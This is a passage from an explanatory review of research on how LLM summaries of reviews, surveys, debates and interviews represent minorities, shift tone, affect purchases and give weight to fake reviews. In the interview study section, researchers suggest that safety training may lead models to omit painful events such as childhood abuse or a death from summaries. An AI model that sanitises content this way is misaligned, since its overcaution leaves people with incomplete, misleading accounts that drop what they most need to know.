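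The direction of the finding is still fairly credible because it appears under two definitions that select different people, but its size is much less certain.

### Rarity, hesitation and the limits of a larger sample

Zhu and colleagues propose two reasons for the gap. The first is rarity, since a model is more likely to miss a point it reads three times than one it reads 300 times. They use this to explain why the gap was larger on tariffs, where fewer participants placed themselves in the minority. The second is hesitant wording. Someone who writes "I may be wrong, but perhaps some factories will come back" gives a summariser a less definite claim to report than someone who writes "Tariffs bring back factories."

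Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, reports that a comment's shortness, its distance in meaning from other comments, and its style of argument each independently helped to predict how well a summary represented the person who wrote it. Shortness and style have little to do with the merit of an opinion, yet a summary may represent two people who report the same danger unequally well because one of them writes with more confidence.

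Hesitant wording could also affect the measurement. If someone expressed a view with several qualifications and the summary states it firmly, the two may look like a poor match even though the summary includes the view.

LLMs can recognise an opinion in a single answer and report it when asked for it specifically, so most omissions probably occur when they have to choose which of many views to fit into a few sentences. *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds* used GPT-4o to label the themes in individual survey answers about climate change. GPT-4o reached "almost perfect" agreement with both human coders on every theme, for less than one US cent per answer. It sometimes mislabelled answers that missed the question, for instance by treating general advice against waste as something that would change the writer's mind. Ri and colleagues found that LLMs can also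 summarise a single political perspective with good coverage.

Giving the model more opinions doesn't stop it from leaving some out. In DeliberationBank, average scores rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that LLMs don't make use of larger collections. The scores may instead have levelled off because 100 people had already made most of the common points.

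Neither case shows that 100 opinions are enough. If 1% of people hold a view, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it completely, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. In the earlier example, leaving out 1% of the participants would lower the average score by only 0.004. The average can therefore stay flat even if results for small minorities get much better or worse.

### Does the order of comments matter?

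The first version of the paper listed sensitivity to input order among its findings. In the revision, tests with two models found no effect of order, although the introduction still mentions "order bias". *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), published seven months after the revision, cites the paper as evidence that LLM summaries are sensitive to order.

Order does matter in some other settings. In the European Parliament debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied, how closely a summary matched a speech depended more on the speaker's place in the debate than on the language of the speech. Their statistical model implies that a Claude Sonnet 4 summary would score about 0.46 for similarity to the first speaker's speech, 0.16 for a speaker two-thirds of the way through, and 0.22 for the last. For GPT-5, the predicted score falls much less, from 0.50 for the first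 speaker to 0.40 for the last.

The type of text may explain why one study found an effect and the other didn't. Survey participants often repeat each other, so a model that neglects the middle of the list will pick up the same arguments elsewhere. A member of parliament gives a longer speech that may have no close equivalent, and the test checks whether the summary credits that speaker by name. If this explanation is right, a summary could still miss one survey participant's unusual point despite the null result for average opinions, because that point, like the speech, isn't repeated elsewhere. The length of the summary may matter too. Ma cites earlier research in which some models favoured the start of the input especially strongly when they wrote extremely short summaries, the kind most shopping sites display.

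### Who speaks, and what about

Language and politics also affected who was represented in the parliamentary summaries. Cunningham and colleagues used debates from 2005 and 2006, during the Parliament's sixth term, because the Parliament stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts after that term. Each model summarised every debate in English twice, once from the original languages and once from the official English translation.

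The researchers expected speakers of less widely used languages to be at a disadvantage only in the first case, but these speakers were at a disadvantage in both. One possible reason is that the Parliament often translated through an intermediate language, so meaning could be lost twice. The measurement may also be at fault, because the software that compared speeches with summaries is less reliable in languages with little training data. Both Claude models clearly represented people worse when they spoke a language other than English. Two small models showed no such difference, but only because they represented speakers in the middle of a debate so badly in every language.

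Left-of-centre parties fared somewhat better than others, mainly because the summaries left out less of what their members said. The summaries did not noticeably distort the other parties' positions more often. The Coverage Parity results showed a similar slight tilt towards left-leaning tweets, but these summaries cover elected representatives, and readers might use them to judge those representatives' work.

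Some omissions do not depend on how many people share a view. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used three small open models to summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Each summary covered one person, so a majority's views could not displace anyone else's. Three psychology researchers who knew the interviews well read eight of them in full and commented on the summaries.

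Subbiah and colleagues repeatedly found that the models left out or glossed over painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Another woman spoke at length about being sexually abused as a child, and the summary didn't mention it. The researchers suggest that safety training may lead models to avoid such subjects. If so, the same tendency could affect summaries of reviews, where the rare comments about assault or serious illness are often the ones readers most need. The result would resemble the Turkish hotel summary that reduced reports of sexual harassment to lapses in service.

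The evidence on omissions is informal, however. The models had received only the interview section on life chapters, but the psychologists believed that the summaries covered the whole interview. The researchers therefore discarded two formal questions about completeness and significant omissions. They also removed written comments about other parts of the interview, and report that the pattern was still common in the remaining comments.

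The study also compared people by race and gender. Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries of Black men's stories were less similar in meaning to the originals than its summaries of any other group's stories. All three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among a speaker's values when the prompt said he was a Black man. One summary attributed a "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had described few positive encounters with them while growing up. Many of the shifts were small, and Subbiah and colleagues accept that some of the models may still be good enough to use. They could not send private interviews to commercial systems, so the largest model they tested had eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

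### Would people leave out less?

DeliberationBank compares LLMs only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a civil servant would summarize the same 1,000 comments better. Research on human summaries gives little reason to expect that they would.

In a 2023 study of proportional representation, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with people at summarising sets of eight reviews. They called a summary unfair if any group received less than 80% of its proportional share. When they traced the summaries' words back to the reviews, 95% of the human summaries of Amazon products were unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's. For Yelp businesses, the figures were 68% and 21%.

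However, the result depended on the matching method. With BARTScore, which uses a language model to compare whole texts, people did slightly better than GPT-3.5. On Amazon reviews, 92% of people's summaries were unfair, compared with 93% of GPT-3.5's. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 56% and 64%. BARTScore is also the method for which the researchers report a correlation of about 0.91 with human assessments of each group's share. A cautious reading is that people had no clear advantage over GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The comparison also used only eight reviews at a time. People would presumably find hundreds much harder, since they get tired and have to rely on notes.

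Rare themes are difficult for human analysts as well. In *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers*, ChatGPT and experienced researchers looked for themes in 30 Japanese interviews about "sacred moments" in medical care. Both were consistent on themes that appeared in more than 25 interviews and less consistent on themes that appeared in fewer than nine. The disadvantage of minority views therefore seems to come partly from the task itself, not only from the use of AI.

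In one trial, an LLM gave a minority more weight than its share of the group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews this trial of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement intended to win broad support. The trial defined the minority as the smaller side on the question. The system's first statements weighted the two sides roughly in proportion to their size, but after participants wrote criticisms, the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

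That preference is weaker evidence than it may seem. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that high ratings show only that people found a statement acceptable, not whether they worked through their disagreement or just accepted agreeable wording. A vague statement can please both sides by omitting what they disagree about. The weighting result is more relevant here, and it suggests that an LLM need not neglect minorities. The Habermas Machine let people object to the first draft. Nobody in DeliberationBank had that chance, and neither do customers whose reviews are summarized on a shopping site.

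## How summaries change the tone of reviews, and what buyers then do

An opinion summary can mention every common complaint and still sound kinder or harsher than the reviews behind it. A study found Tripadvisor's AI summaries much more positive than guests' reviews, while sellers on Amazon complained that AI summaries exaggerated criticism. Both can be right, because they judged different systems in different ways.

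### Kind on Tripadvisor, harsh on Amazon

Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, collected Tripadvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities in November 2025, along with 96,630 guest reviews from the previous 12 months. They scored every text with VADER, a program that rates sentiment from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap of 0.23 was 1.3 times its standard deviation, so the summary probably scored higher than the reviews at a large majority of hotels.

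The gap was widest for hotels rated about 2.5 to 3 stars and shrank towards zero for those near five. It reached 0.45 for low-quality hotels and was also wider for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that training LLMs to be helpful and safe makes them tend to use positive language, and that this tendency dominates when the reviews contain little information. They argue that such summaries may count as deceptive under American consumer law, where the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects a decision.

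An earlier set of Tripadvisor summaries was also positive. In *The Effect of Review Summary*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues found that summaries for 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York had an average sentiment of 0.87. The lowest score was −0.96, so the system could write a harsh summary.

Amazon sellers complained about the company's review summaries in late 2023, a few months after they launched. The Star reported that a summary for tennis balls with more than 4,300 ratings mentioned disappointment with the smell, though only seven reviews referred to an odour. A summary for mason jars with more than 3,000 ratings warned of rusting lids because of 16 complaints. Another said that "some find the item is of poor quality" about a product with 1,400 four- and five-star ratings, where less than 2% of feedback was critical.

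Sellers are unlikely to complain when a summary leaves out criticism, but the journalists checked dozens of summaries themselves and found that this also happened. One backpack's summary didn't mention its poor-quality straps, although more than 900 customers had complained about them. Those complaints equalled about 4% of the backpack's 21,315 ratings, compared with 0.5% for the rusting lids. The examples suggest that Amazon's system was inconsistent in 2023, rather than always too harsh. Amazon replied that it had heard very few concerns and that the summaries were increasing sellers' sales.

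### How a sentiment score can exaggerate praise

The Tripadvisor result depends on how VADER works. The program looks up each word in a list of scores, in which "good" is worth 1.9 points and "horrible" −2.5. It makes some adjustments, for example for negation and emphasis, adds the points up to a total x, and converts the total to a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

A total of 4 gives a score of 0.72 and a total of 10 gives 0.93, which are close to the averages for the reviews and the summaries respectively. But a higher score need not mean stronger praise. "Good location, good breakfast" has a total of 3.8 and scores 0.70, while a text that calls five things good has a total of 9.5 and scores 0.93. The second text praises more things, but none of them more strongly. Summaries are meant to cover many things. Those that Cheng and colleagues collected came with an average of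 seven hotel attributes each, and a text that calls seven things good scores 0.96.

Averaging adds to the problem. Suppose every review of a hotel is either pure praise, with a total of 8 and a score of 0.90, or pure criticism, with a total of −8 and a score of −0.90. Suppose also that the summary makes twice as many points as a single review and divides them between praise and criticism in the same proportions as the reviews.

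| Share of positive reviews | Average score of the reviews | Score of the proportional summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.96 | +0.24 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.45 | −0.90 | −0.45 |

When 90% of reviews are positive, a perfectly balanced summary produces almost the same gap that Quan and Shen found. The formula flattens out at high totals, so a little criticism barely lowers the score of a mostly positive summary. A negative review lowers the average score of the reviews much more.

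This arithmetic also reproduces part of the pattern across hotels, with a small gap for the best ones and a larger gap for those with mixed reviews. But if the reviews were all either five stars or one star, the gap would peak at an average of about 3.6 stars and disappear at 3, whereas the real gap peaked between 2.5 and 3. Reviewers who give two or three stars may use enough polite words for VADER to score their reviews as mildly positive, or the summaries may really have softened their criticism. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why hotels with few reviews had wider gaps.

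Quan and Shen list their reliance on VADER as a limitation. Better evidence of softening comes from reading the texts, as Pasola did with the "spotless" resort where guests had reported food poisoning. Such cases show that serious distortion happens, but Pasola went looking for them, so they don't show how often it happens. A more direct test than VADER would have people read each summary and guess the hotel's star rating, then compare their guesses with the real ratings.

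### Coverage, tone and star ratings

The portable speaker from the earlier examples shows why different measures can disagree about the same summary. If the 70 reviewers who praise the sound give five stars, and the 30 who dislike the battery or report overheating give two, the average rating is 4.1. Here are two possible summaries:

- "Customers adore the superb sound. Some mention modest battery life. Some notice slight warmth while charging."
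- "Customers like the sound. Some hate the feeble battery. Some report dangerous overheating."

Both versions make the same three points, so a measure of coverage would score them almost equally, but their tone is very different. Compared with a rating of 4.1, the version with "slight warmth" sounds too kind and the one with "dangerous overheating" sounds too harsh, because two of its three sentences criticise a product that most buyers gave five stars.

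Amazon's sellers compared the space given to criticism with the star rating, and Li and colleagues, who found that LLMs over-represented negative reviews, measured coverage. Quan and Shen compared the tone of the summary with that of the reviews. All three findings could be true of a single summary that gives critics more than their share of the space but describes their complaints in mild words.

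The star rating isn't a perfect standard either. It records how satisfied people were overall, but a reader of the speaker reviews needs to know about the ten faults even when the average is high. The summary that sounds too harsh for 4.1 stars is more useful to somebody who plans to charge the speaker overnight.

### Framing changes in six models

An LLM can judge the tone of a whole text instead of adding up its words. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, used this approach to look for framing changes, meaning summaries that read as positive, neutral or negative when their source read otherwise. Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary, and the framing-change rate was the share of pairs with different labels:

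φ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[label of source i ≠ label of summary i]

| Model | Amazon reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average of all twelve figures is 26.42%, the rate in the final paper. The first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave 21.86% because it didn't include Gemma and Qwen. UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives 26.5% as the rate for reviews, but that figure appears to include the news interviews. The average for reviews alone is 22.4%.

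Each summary covered a single review, so the experiment shows how a model summarizes one person's opinion, not how it weighs many people's opinions. The reviews were also unusually long. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that they had chosen the 1,000 longest, which averaged 2,180 tokens, or about 1,600 words. Most reviews are far shorter, which gives a model less to leave out. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

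Some of the framing changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini's label matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary changed the tone, which is as high as the rate for the two Llama models. The real share of false changes is probably lower, because a model that mislabels a review is likely to mislabel its summary the same way, and because a star rating doesn't always match what the customer wrote. Still, the higher rates for Gemma, Qwen and Phi-3 are better evidence of real changes in tone than the lower ones.

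One of the paper's examples shows how hard the labelling is. A customer praised a Samsung tablet's apps and screen options at length, then listed several faults and ended by returning it. GPT-3.5's summary kept some of the praise, listed the faults and said the customer would be returning the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counted as a framing change. A shopper might well think the summary got the customer's verdict right.

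When the first four models summarized Amazon reviews, the most common change in tone was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% for the Llama models and GPT-3.5 and 21% for Phi-3. Changes from negative to neutral came next, at 3% to 7%. Only about 4% of summaries turned positive after a neutral or negative original. Most of the changes therefore made the tone more neutral. If most of the original reviews were positive, as is usual on Amazon, there were more positive reviews that could become neutral. These figures don't support the claim in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models tend to lean positive.

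Part of the reason may be the order in which reviewers make their points. Alessa and colleagues compared each summary with the beginning, middle and end of its source. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was clearly closer in meaning to the beginning than to the middle. For Gemma 3 27B's summaries of reviews, the rate was 23.7%. If a customer starts with what they like and ends with what went wrong, a summary that favors the beginning would make them seem happier than they were.

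The researchers also tried 18 ways of reducing these problems, and none worked in every case. With Llama 3 8B, making negative words less likely as the model wrote cut framing changes in reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but it raised the rate at which summaries favoured the beginning of the text from 7.0% to 18.4%. It's also an odd fix for reviews, since an accurate summary may need negative words. Instructing the model to preserve the original sentiment didn't reduce framing changes, which occurred at a rate of 15.2%.

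### Would people buy it?

Alessa and colleagues then tested whether a framing change affects what people want to buy. Seventy participants read either original reviews or LLM summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

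The final paper describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms.

However, the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive text, including the most extreme changes. The experiment shows that such a summary can be very persuasive, but it is weak evidence of the effect of summaries in general. If about 4% of summaries turn positive, and each of those raises willingness to buy by 32 points, the average rise across all summaries would be just over one point. Summaries that became more negative would offset some of that.

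The summaries were also shorter and easier to read than the long reviews, and people may like a product more when they can understand its features quickly. A third group reading short, faithful summaries would separate this effect from the effect of tone. Participants only said what they would buy and didn't spend any money.

The difference was almost certainly real for these products, though the reported test result (χ² = 78) may overstate the certainty. It implies roughly 700 answers, or about ten per person, and a standard chi-squared test treats them all as independent. But someone who is easily tempted by one headlamp may be easily tempted by the next. The analysis of prices used a model that can allow for such differences between people, and it also found a significant effect.

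Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* linked the purchase result to a 60% hallucination rate when users asked about the reviews. That rate comes from a separate test, unrelated to products, in which models had to judge whether news stories from after their training were true.

### Real purchases

A much larger experiment did measure real purchases, and randomly varied whether the summary mentioned weaknesses. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with a car-buying site in Asia where the average price was about $62,000. Between November 2024 and August 2025, they assigned 152,634 users to seven groups of about 21,000 to 23,000 each. One group saw no summary. The other six saw a summary of either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, with a label crediting AI, a label crediting a human editor, or no label.

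| Label on the summary | Purchases, strengths and weaknesses | Purchases, strengths only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 85 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 97 | 110 |
| "AI-Generated" | 38 | 87 |

The group without a summary made 60 purchases. When the summary had no AI label, removing the weaknesses from it raised purchases from 70 to 85, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With the AI label, the same change more than doubled purchases, from 38 to 87.

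The AI label had the opposite effect on people's first step, asking to talk to a dealer. Users who saw a balanced summary with the label did this for about 2.97% of the cars they looked at, compared with 2.51% without it. Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume AI has processed many reviews, so they take both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. They think the strengths make people curious, but the weaknesses put them off when they are about to spend $62,000. The experiment didn't measure what users were thinking, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

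With so few purchases in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and people may react differently when buying tennis balls. Even so, on this site, labelling a balanced summary as AI-generated made it less profitable, and leaving out the weaknesses removed the loss. This gives companies that label their summaries an incentive to omit weaknesses. Some companies now face this choice because China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

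Other studies that compare having a summary with having none generally find that summaries increase sales. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) describes a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. Summaries raised purchase rates, and users spent less time on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. Users responded best to summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read, which suggests that summaries don't need to be effusive to increase bookings. *The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* (2025) found that summaries on two Chinese shopping-deal sites made people decide faster and hesitate less.

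In *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, Wang and Wang followed 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024. They compared changes in sales for products that received a summary with changes for products that didn't, and found that summaries increased sales. The effect was stronger for products that had higher average ratings or that customers disagreed about more.

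This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. Amazon decided which products received summaries, and it may have chosen ones whose sales were already likely to grow. Wang and Wang argue that sellers had no say, but that rules out selection only by sellers, not by Amazon. Because Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, they estimated sales from each product's position in Amazon's sales rankings, where a product can rise only if another falls. If a summary persuades someone to buy one kettle instead of another, the comparison counts a gain for one and a loss for the other, even though the customer would have bought a kettle anyway.

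### After the stay

More sales don't show that buyers made better choices. Hotels are a useful test because guests often rate their stay afterwards. Nordqvist describes a study of Ctrip, a sister site of Trip.com that began adding summaries in late 2023. Ctrip introduced summaries at different times in different cities, so the researchers could compare hotels in five cities before and after, with hotels that didn't yet have them as a control group. After the summaries appeared, guests' ratings were lower on average and more varied.

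A randomised experiment by the same researchers suggests why. Participants who read positively slanted summaries expected more from their trip, but the slant had little effect on their expectations about objective facts such as distance. People can check a hotel's distance from the airport on a map, but they rely on other guests to learn how noisy it is at night. If a summary leaves out complaints about noise, a light sleeper may book a room they would otherwise have avoided, and rate it badly.

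The experiment measured expectations before a trip and the rollout study measured ratings after one, so neither traced the whole path from a slanted summary to a disappointed guest. The lower ratings could also have another explanation. If summaries bring in customers who would otherwise have booked elsewhere or not at all, the hotel may suit some of them less well than it suits its usual guests, even when the summary is accurate. That would also make ratings more varied.

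Results from Tripadvisor point the other way, at least in the United States. Cheng and colleagues compared reviews of the same 619 hotels on Tripadvisor and on Expedia, which had no AI summaries. Real changes in quality, such as a renovation, should affect reviews on both sites, so the comparison accounts for them. In the three months after Tripadvisor launched its summaries in November 2023, the number of new reviews fell by 18% relative to Expedia, and the average rating rose by 0.056 stars. Reviews also became about 4% shorter, although this was only marginally significant.

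A second study of Tripadvisor, which covered hotels in Singapore and which Nordqvist also describes, agrees only on the number of reviews:

| | Ctrip, five cities | Tripadvisor, three US states | Tripadvisor, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of new reviews | Not given | Down 18% | Down 27.5% |
| Ratings | Lower, more varied | Up 0.056 stars | Slightly lower |
| Length of reviews | Not given | Down about 4% | Longer |
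| Reviews that declined most | Not given | Strongly negative | Highly rated |

The fall in the number of reviews is the most reliable of these findings, since both Tripadvisor studies found it and it was large. It is also plausible, because a guest who sees that the summary already mentions the friendly staff may see no need to repeat it. In the American study, the decline was steeper where the summary drew on more reviews, covered more attributes or was easier to read. Experienced reviewers cut back significantly.

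The effect on ratings is much less clear. It depends on which guests stop writing reviews and on how satisfied those who still write are, and these can change separately. A hotel might normally get 100 new reviews averaging 4.2 stars. If it loses 18 of them and the average rises by 0.056, the missing reviews must have averaged about 3.9 stars, assuming nobody else changed their rating. If all 18 had been one-star reviews, the average would have risen to 4.9. So even if strongly negative reviews fell the most, the hotel must also have lost many favourable ones.

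Timing might explain some of the disagreement. A summary can raise guests' expectations, and so lead to disappointment, only if they read it before booking. Many people who reviewed an American hotel in the first three months after summaries appeared had probably booked before then. They could still copy a summary's tone or decide not to write a review, but the summary hadn't raised their expectations when they booked. If this is right, ratings on Tripadvisor might rise at first and fall later, which a longer study could check.

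### How a summary changes its own source

Summaries that influence reviewers can also affect later summaries, which draw on the new reviews. Tripadvisor's summaries cover only the previous 12 months, so a hotel that received one in November 2023 had, a year later, a summary based entirely on reviews from people who could have read an earlier one. The reviews in Quan and Shen's comparison date from November 2024 onwards, so at some hotels their baseline of 0.71 may already reflect the influence of AI summaries.

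Some guests imitate what they read. Cheng and colleagues found that reviews became more similar to the summaries in topic, sentiment, length and readability, mainly among inexperienced reviewers. Others may react against a summary that raised their hopes, as the Ctrip results suggest. A simple model shows how much depends on which reaction is stronger. Let q be the average rating that guests would give if they had never seen a summary. Let b be how much better the summary sounds than the reviews it is based on, in stars, and let k be how far guests move from their own opinion towards the summary. If the current average rating is r, the next one is:

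r_next = q + k(r + b − q)

As long as k is between −1 and 1, the ratings settle at q + kb/(1 − k), and the summary sounds like a rating of q + b/(1 − k). Take a hotel that deserves 4 stars and summaries that always sound 0.2 stars too kind:

| How guests react | k | Ratings settle at | Summary sounds like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the summary | 0 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Move a fifth of the way towards it | 0.2 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
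| Move halfway towards it | 0.5 | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| Move a fifth of the way in the opposite direction | −0.2 | 3.97 | 4.17 |

When guests imitate the summary, its error grows, but only up to a limit, because they still report their own experience too. With k at 0.5, the error doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 stars. An auditor who compared the summary only with the current reviews would find a gap of 0.2 stars and miss the other 0.2. When guests react against the summary, its error shrinks slightly, but the hotel gets lower ratings than it deserves because of a summary it didn't write.

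The model leaves out people who stop writing reviews, and for rare problems they may matter more than any change in tone. If 1% of reviewers would mention a particular fault, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 reviews mentions it. If the people who stop writing are a random selection, that chance rises to 44% with 18% fewer reviews and to 48% with 27.5% fewer. If strongly negative reviews decline most, as in the American study, the chance is higher still. When no review mentions the fault, the next summary can't either, and future guests have no warning.

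Nordqvist points out that neither the Ctrip study nor the Singapore one followed this full cycle over the long term. A platform could do so by hiding the summary from a random group of users for a year or more and comparing the reviews they write with everyone else's. The platform would also get reviews that its own summaries hadn't influenced.

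## How fake reviews gain weight in a summary

A fake review is presented as independent, but its author writes for pay or another reward, or has no real experience of the product. Such reviews would distort a summary even if every review counted equally. In *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that fake reviews on Amazon count for more than genuine ones. Their most direct evidence suggests a modest effect, and their more striking figures probably have other causes as well.

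### How Amazon turns reviews into check marks

Amazon has published only an outline of its system. Its engineers explained the basics in a blog post that a Hong Kong college has republished, HKU SPACE's *Going beyond AI assistants*. Traditional machine learning extracts keywords and scores sentiment, and small language models write the text. Zhai and Ching combine this outline with Amazon's other statements to reconstruct four steps:

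1. Software finds the keywords that reviewers mention most often, such as "sound quality" or "battery life".
2. It takes the reviews that mention each keyword and labels each mention positive or negative.
3. It combines these labels into one verdict per keyword.
4. A small language model turns the keywords and verdicts into a paragraph.

Shoppers can see the verdict on each feature as well as the summary paragraph. Amazon explains that a green check mark means most feedback on a feature is positive, an orange minus means most is negative, and grey means neither. No product in Zhai and Ching's data had more than eight keywords.

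If the reconstruction is right, a review that mentions none of the chosen keywords has no influence on the summary, even though its star rating still counts towards the average. Amazon hasn't explicitly confirmed this, but it follows naturally from scoring sentiment one keyword at a time.

Two of Amazon's safeguards do little against organised fakes. The company uses only reviews from verified purchases, but sellers can refund paid reviewers who buy the product. It also requires several customers to share an opinion before the summary mentions it. That rule keeps out one person's false claim, but a batch of similar fake reviews can satisfy it.

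### Why similar reviews count for more

Someone who has used a portable speaker for a month might write about a camping trip or a neighbour who complained about the bass, while someone paid to praise an unfamiliar speaker is more likely to mention general merits, such as good sound and an attractive design. Zhai and Ching therefore treat writing a review as drawing topics from a pool. Fake reviewers draw from a smaller pool, and they draw more topics because their reviews are longer.

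Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each fake reviewer picks three topics at random from a pool of six, and each genuine reviewer picks two from a pool of 20. Two fake reviews then have a 95% chance of sharing at least one topic, compared with 19% for two genuine ones. A program that looks for common themes will find the fake reviews' topics much more easily.

The same preference for common themes that can push ten reports of overheating out of a summary therefore helps fake reviews.

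### The test on archived reviews

Zhai and Ching tested whether fake reviews fall into themes more often than authentic ones, using an archive of Amazon reviews compiled by Brett Hollenbeck. They counted a review as fake if it gave five stars to a product whose seller appeared in an earlier study's list of review buyers, and if it came from someone another study had classified as a fake reviewer. They called all other reviews authentic. The main test used products with more than 40 reviews, more than 20 of them fake.

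Software converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program called HDBSCAN then grouped reviews with similar embeddings and set aside those that fit no group. Some widely used keyword tools begin the same way, so a grouped review stands for one that mentions a common theme.

| | Fake | All authentic | Authentic, five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
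| Share that fall in a theme | 50.35% | 41.74% | 44.09% |
| Average similarity between reviews | 0.203 | 0.174 | 0.189 |
| Average length in words | 61 | 45 | 40 |

The fake reviews were also slightly more enthusiastic. GPT-4.1 scored their text at 4.66 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.57 for authentic five-star reviews.

Every review classified as fake had five stars, so the five-star column is the fairer comparison. Against authentic five-star reviews, the gap in the share that fall in a theme shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 6.3. The difference between the two authentic columns also means that authentic reviews with fewer than five stars were less likely to fall in a theme than those with five, so theme-finding may favour praise slightly even when there are no fake reviews.

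Now suppose that 20 of the 100 speaker reviews are fake. If a share f of the reviews is fake, and fake and authentic reviews fall in themes at rates a and b, the fake share of the material that the system uses is:

s = fa / [fa + (1 − f)b]

At the archive's rates, about 10 of the 20 fake reviews and 33 of the 80 authentic ones fall in themes. Fake reviews then make up 23% of the material used, compared with 20% of all the reviews.

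If the fake reviews all give five stars and the authentic ones average four, the average of all 100 is 4.20. The average of those in themes is 4.23, assuming that the authentic reviews in themes are typical of the rest. With these two rates, the fakes' extra weight can't raise the average by more than 0.05 stars, whatever their share, because it matters little when nearly all the reviews are authentic or nearly all are fake. In this example, the 20 fakes do most of the harm just by being included, which raises the average from 4.00 to 4.20.

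Small shifts in opinion can still matter when the system turns reviews into a verdict. Suppose 40 genuine reviewers mention the battery, half of them favourably, so the keyword is grey. Ten fake reviews that praise the battery would make 30 of the 50 mentions positive. If a simple majority is enough to turn the keyword green, shoppers can't tell this battery from one that almost everybody likes.

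The gap also depends on the embedding software. With a second program, 66.9% of fake reviews fell in themes, compared with 62.9% of all authentic reviews and 65.4% of authentic five-star ones. The difference between fake and authentic five-star reviews was not statistically significant. In the speaker example, the fakes would make up 21% of the material, almost the same as their true share.

### Counting mentions instead of reviews

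A review that praises the sound, the battery and the design can affect a summary's verdict on all three, so counting it once may understate its influence. In a preliminary draft of April 2026, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching therefore took a new sample from the archive and counted the keywords in each review. They took one set of keywords from Amazon's product pages and generated two others with BERTopic and Top2Vec, open-source programs that find topics in text.

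The last column below applies their results, and the January ones, to 20 fake reviews among 100.

| Method | Fake | Authentic | Fakes' share of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in themes, first embedding | 50.35% | 41.74% | 23% |
| Reviews in themes, second embedding | 66.92% | 62.86% | 21% |
| Amazon's keywords per review | 0.400 | 0.210 | 32% |
| BERTopic's keywords per review | 0.713 | 0.527 | 25% |
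| Top2Vec's keywords per review | 0.177 | 0.099 | 31% |

Every method gives fake reviews more weight than their share of the reviews, by between one and 12 percentage points. If fake reviews had 32% of the weight, the average in the speaker example would rise from 4.20 to 4.32 stars, four times the increase from the main January test.

Fake reviews mention more keywords partly because they are longer. In the April sample, they averaged 58 words, compared with 46 for authentic reviews. Per word, fake reviews mentioned Amazon's keywords about 50% more often than authentic ones did, but BERTopic's keywords only about 8% more often, so length accounts for most of the difference with BERTopic. This matters for designing a remedy because a system could easily limit the influence of long reviews.

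The result for Amazon's keywords is the closest to the real system, but it relies on Zhai and Ching's own matching of reviews to keywords. Amazon doesn't reveal its matches, so they looked for the exact phrase or a sentence with a very similar meaning. They also collected the keywords in September 2025, years after many of the reviews were written. By then, products in the January version of the archive averaged about 24,000 reviews. A few dozen old fakes are unlikely to have created the keywords on such a page. More likely, they mention the same general features that most customers mention, and so affect the verdicts on those features.

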